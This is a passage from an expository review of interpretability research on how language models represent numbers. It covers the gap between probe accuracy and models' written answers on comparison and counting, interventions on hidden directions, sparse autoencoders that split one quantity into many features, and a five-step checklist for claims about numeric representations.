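A model can fail a task even when a probe extracts the answer from its hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, and compared the written answers with those of a linear probe on the prompt's last token. They then fine-tuned the models on the task, with and without an extra objective that rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

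| Model | Probe | Written answer | After fine-tuning | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

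The paper's title says that models "know more about numbers than they can say", but the probe had an advantage because it was trained on 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model saw one example in its prompt. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, so its score of 50.8 per cent partly reflects a misunderstanding of the task. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent.

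The probes may also do some of the comparison themselves. The two numbers in each pair seem to have had the same number of digits before the researchers rewrote one of them. If so, comparing only the first digits would be right about 94 per cent of the time. A linear probe can make that comparison whenever the hidden state contains both first digits, whether or not the model has compared them.

The extra objective raised average accuracy further, to 94.8 per cent, and helped six of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. This is plausible, but the training changed both the hidden states and the answers. As they acknowledge, they did not change the hidden states while a model was answering, so the result doesn't show that the original models used what the probe found.

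### Counts that do not reach the output

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found a larger gap between probe accuracy and model accuracy in counting. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B had to count how many times an animal appeared in an artificial passage. Linear probes predicted the count with an R² above 0.99, and rounding the probe's prediction gave the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The model was right only 13.7 per cent of the time when it had to choose a digit from 1 to 9, close to the 11 per cent expected by chance.

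Garcia attributes the failure to the output step. A model scores each possible token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and that token's output vector. The direction that encodes the count is nearly perpendicular to the digits' output vectors, with a cosine of at most 0.032, so moving the hidden state along it barely changes the digits' scores.

Two repairs tested this explanation. Retraining only the output vectors for the nine digits raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2 per cent to zero when the model wrote freely. Small changes to the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1 per cent. The model therefore needed changes well before the output step, so misaligned output vectors are at most part of the problem.

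Another of Garcia's results also weakens the explanation. On more natural passages, the unmodified model counted correctly 88.7 per cent of the time. The probe's R² was again above 0.99, and the count direction was nearly perpendicular to the digits' output vectors, as before. So neither measurement distinguishes the passages where the model counts well from those where it fails. The count directions for the two kinds of passage were also nearly perpendicular to each other, so a probe trained on one kind might not work on the other.

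Juan and colleagues show how a model can use directions that do not directly affect its output. They divided their 22 directions in Gemma 4 into nine that directly affect the digit scores and 13 that do not. They then combined the values along the nine from a problem whose answer was 52 with the values along the 13 from a problem whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but its most likely next digit was 7 in 77.6 per cent of cases, because later layers had converted the information in the 13 directions into a digit at the next step.

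The researchers changed the state and obtained the predicted answer, which is the kind of evidence step 4 needs. The result also qualifies step 3. When the two answers were 52 and 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6 per cent of cases, combining the tens digit of 52 with the units digit of 67. The 13 directions may therefore carry the answer's units digit rather than an indivisible quantity.

### One quantity, many features

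Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they avoid the problem of a probe that learns the quantity from its training data. However, they can make one continuous quantity look like many separate concepts, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates with a simple circle.

This happens because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and, in this version, penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose the features are vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and can only have positive strengths. With four features, a point halfway between two neighbors needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight features, the total for a halfway point falls to 1.08, and with 16 it falls to 1.02. Each extra feature reduces the penalty a little, even though the circle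 has only two dimensions. According to the paper, an autoencoder may therefore devote features to such a curve instead of to rarer concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of division in Llama 3.1 8B with five types of sparse autoencoder. For weekdays, different features covered different days. For years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit and others that carry information about the decade. The year 1987 might activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Someone who looked at only one of these features would see either a ten-year cycle or a category, depending on the feature.

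The year features could come partly from the tokenizer. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into 198|7, which separates the decade from the last digit. If the researchers read the hidden state at the last token, a feature for years ending in 7 might largely identify the token "7". Repeating the analysis on a model that keeps each year as a single token would help test this. The weekday features cannot come from such a split, because each weekday name is a single token.

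Researchers can partly regroup the features that a quantity is divided among by looking for features whose activity is related. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together or tend not to be, and recovered groups for temperature and colour. Grouping features whose vectors point in similar directions worked less well, because features for distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions. The number of features that respond to a quantity therefore doesn't show how many concepts the model has, and changing one feature may affect only part of the quantity's range.

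### Checks for a claim about a quantity

A claim that a model represents a quantity needs five checks:

1. **Report the tokenization.** Researchers should state how the tokenizer splits each input and whether the number of tokens rises with the value. In the survey of 120 papers on numeric reasoning, only 11 mentioned tokenization. A baseline that uses only length and digits shows how much of the score the numeral already explains.

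2. **Choose the token position.** In a causal model, only the last token of a numeral can carry information about all its digits. Other quantities may appear later. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for headlines improved when they read the state at an added full stop. If researchers try several positions or layers, they should choose one on separate data before the final test.

3. **Vary the notation.** The final test should include a notation that the probe never saw in training, and the same numeral under different tokenizations. It should also vary the numeral's role. Marjieh and colleagues note that a model can treat 911 as a number or as a string, and its magnitude matters only in the first case.

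4. **Compare geometries.** A line, a logarithmic scale, digit features and circles can all allow a probe to predict a value, so researchers should test cases where they disagree, such as whether 199 is closer to 200 or to 999. A high R² is also compatible with a curve, as for character counts, and a spectral peak does not guarantee separable classes. Finding one geometry does not exclude others, and Levy and Geva say that their digit circles may coexist with other representations of the same number.

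5. **Intervene.** Researchers should change the proposed representation while the model works, predict the new answer in advance and compare the effect with that of equally large random changes. Clear geometry is not enough, since Cacioli found it in layers where interventions had little effect. The best interventions also distinguish between geometries. In 199 + 5, moving the first number up by one on a number line should change the answer from 204 to 205. Moving only its units digit one step around a circle turns 199 into 190, so the answer should be 195.
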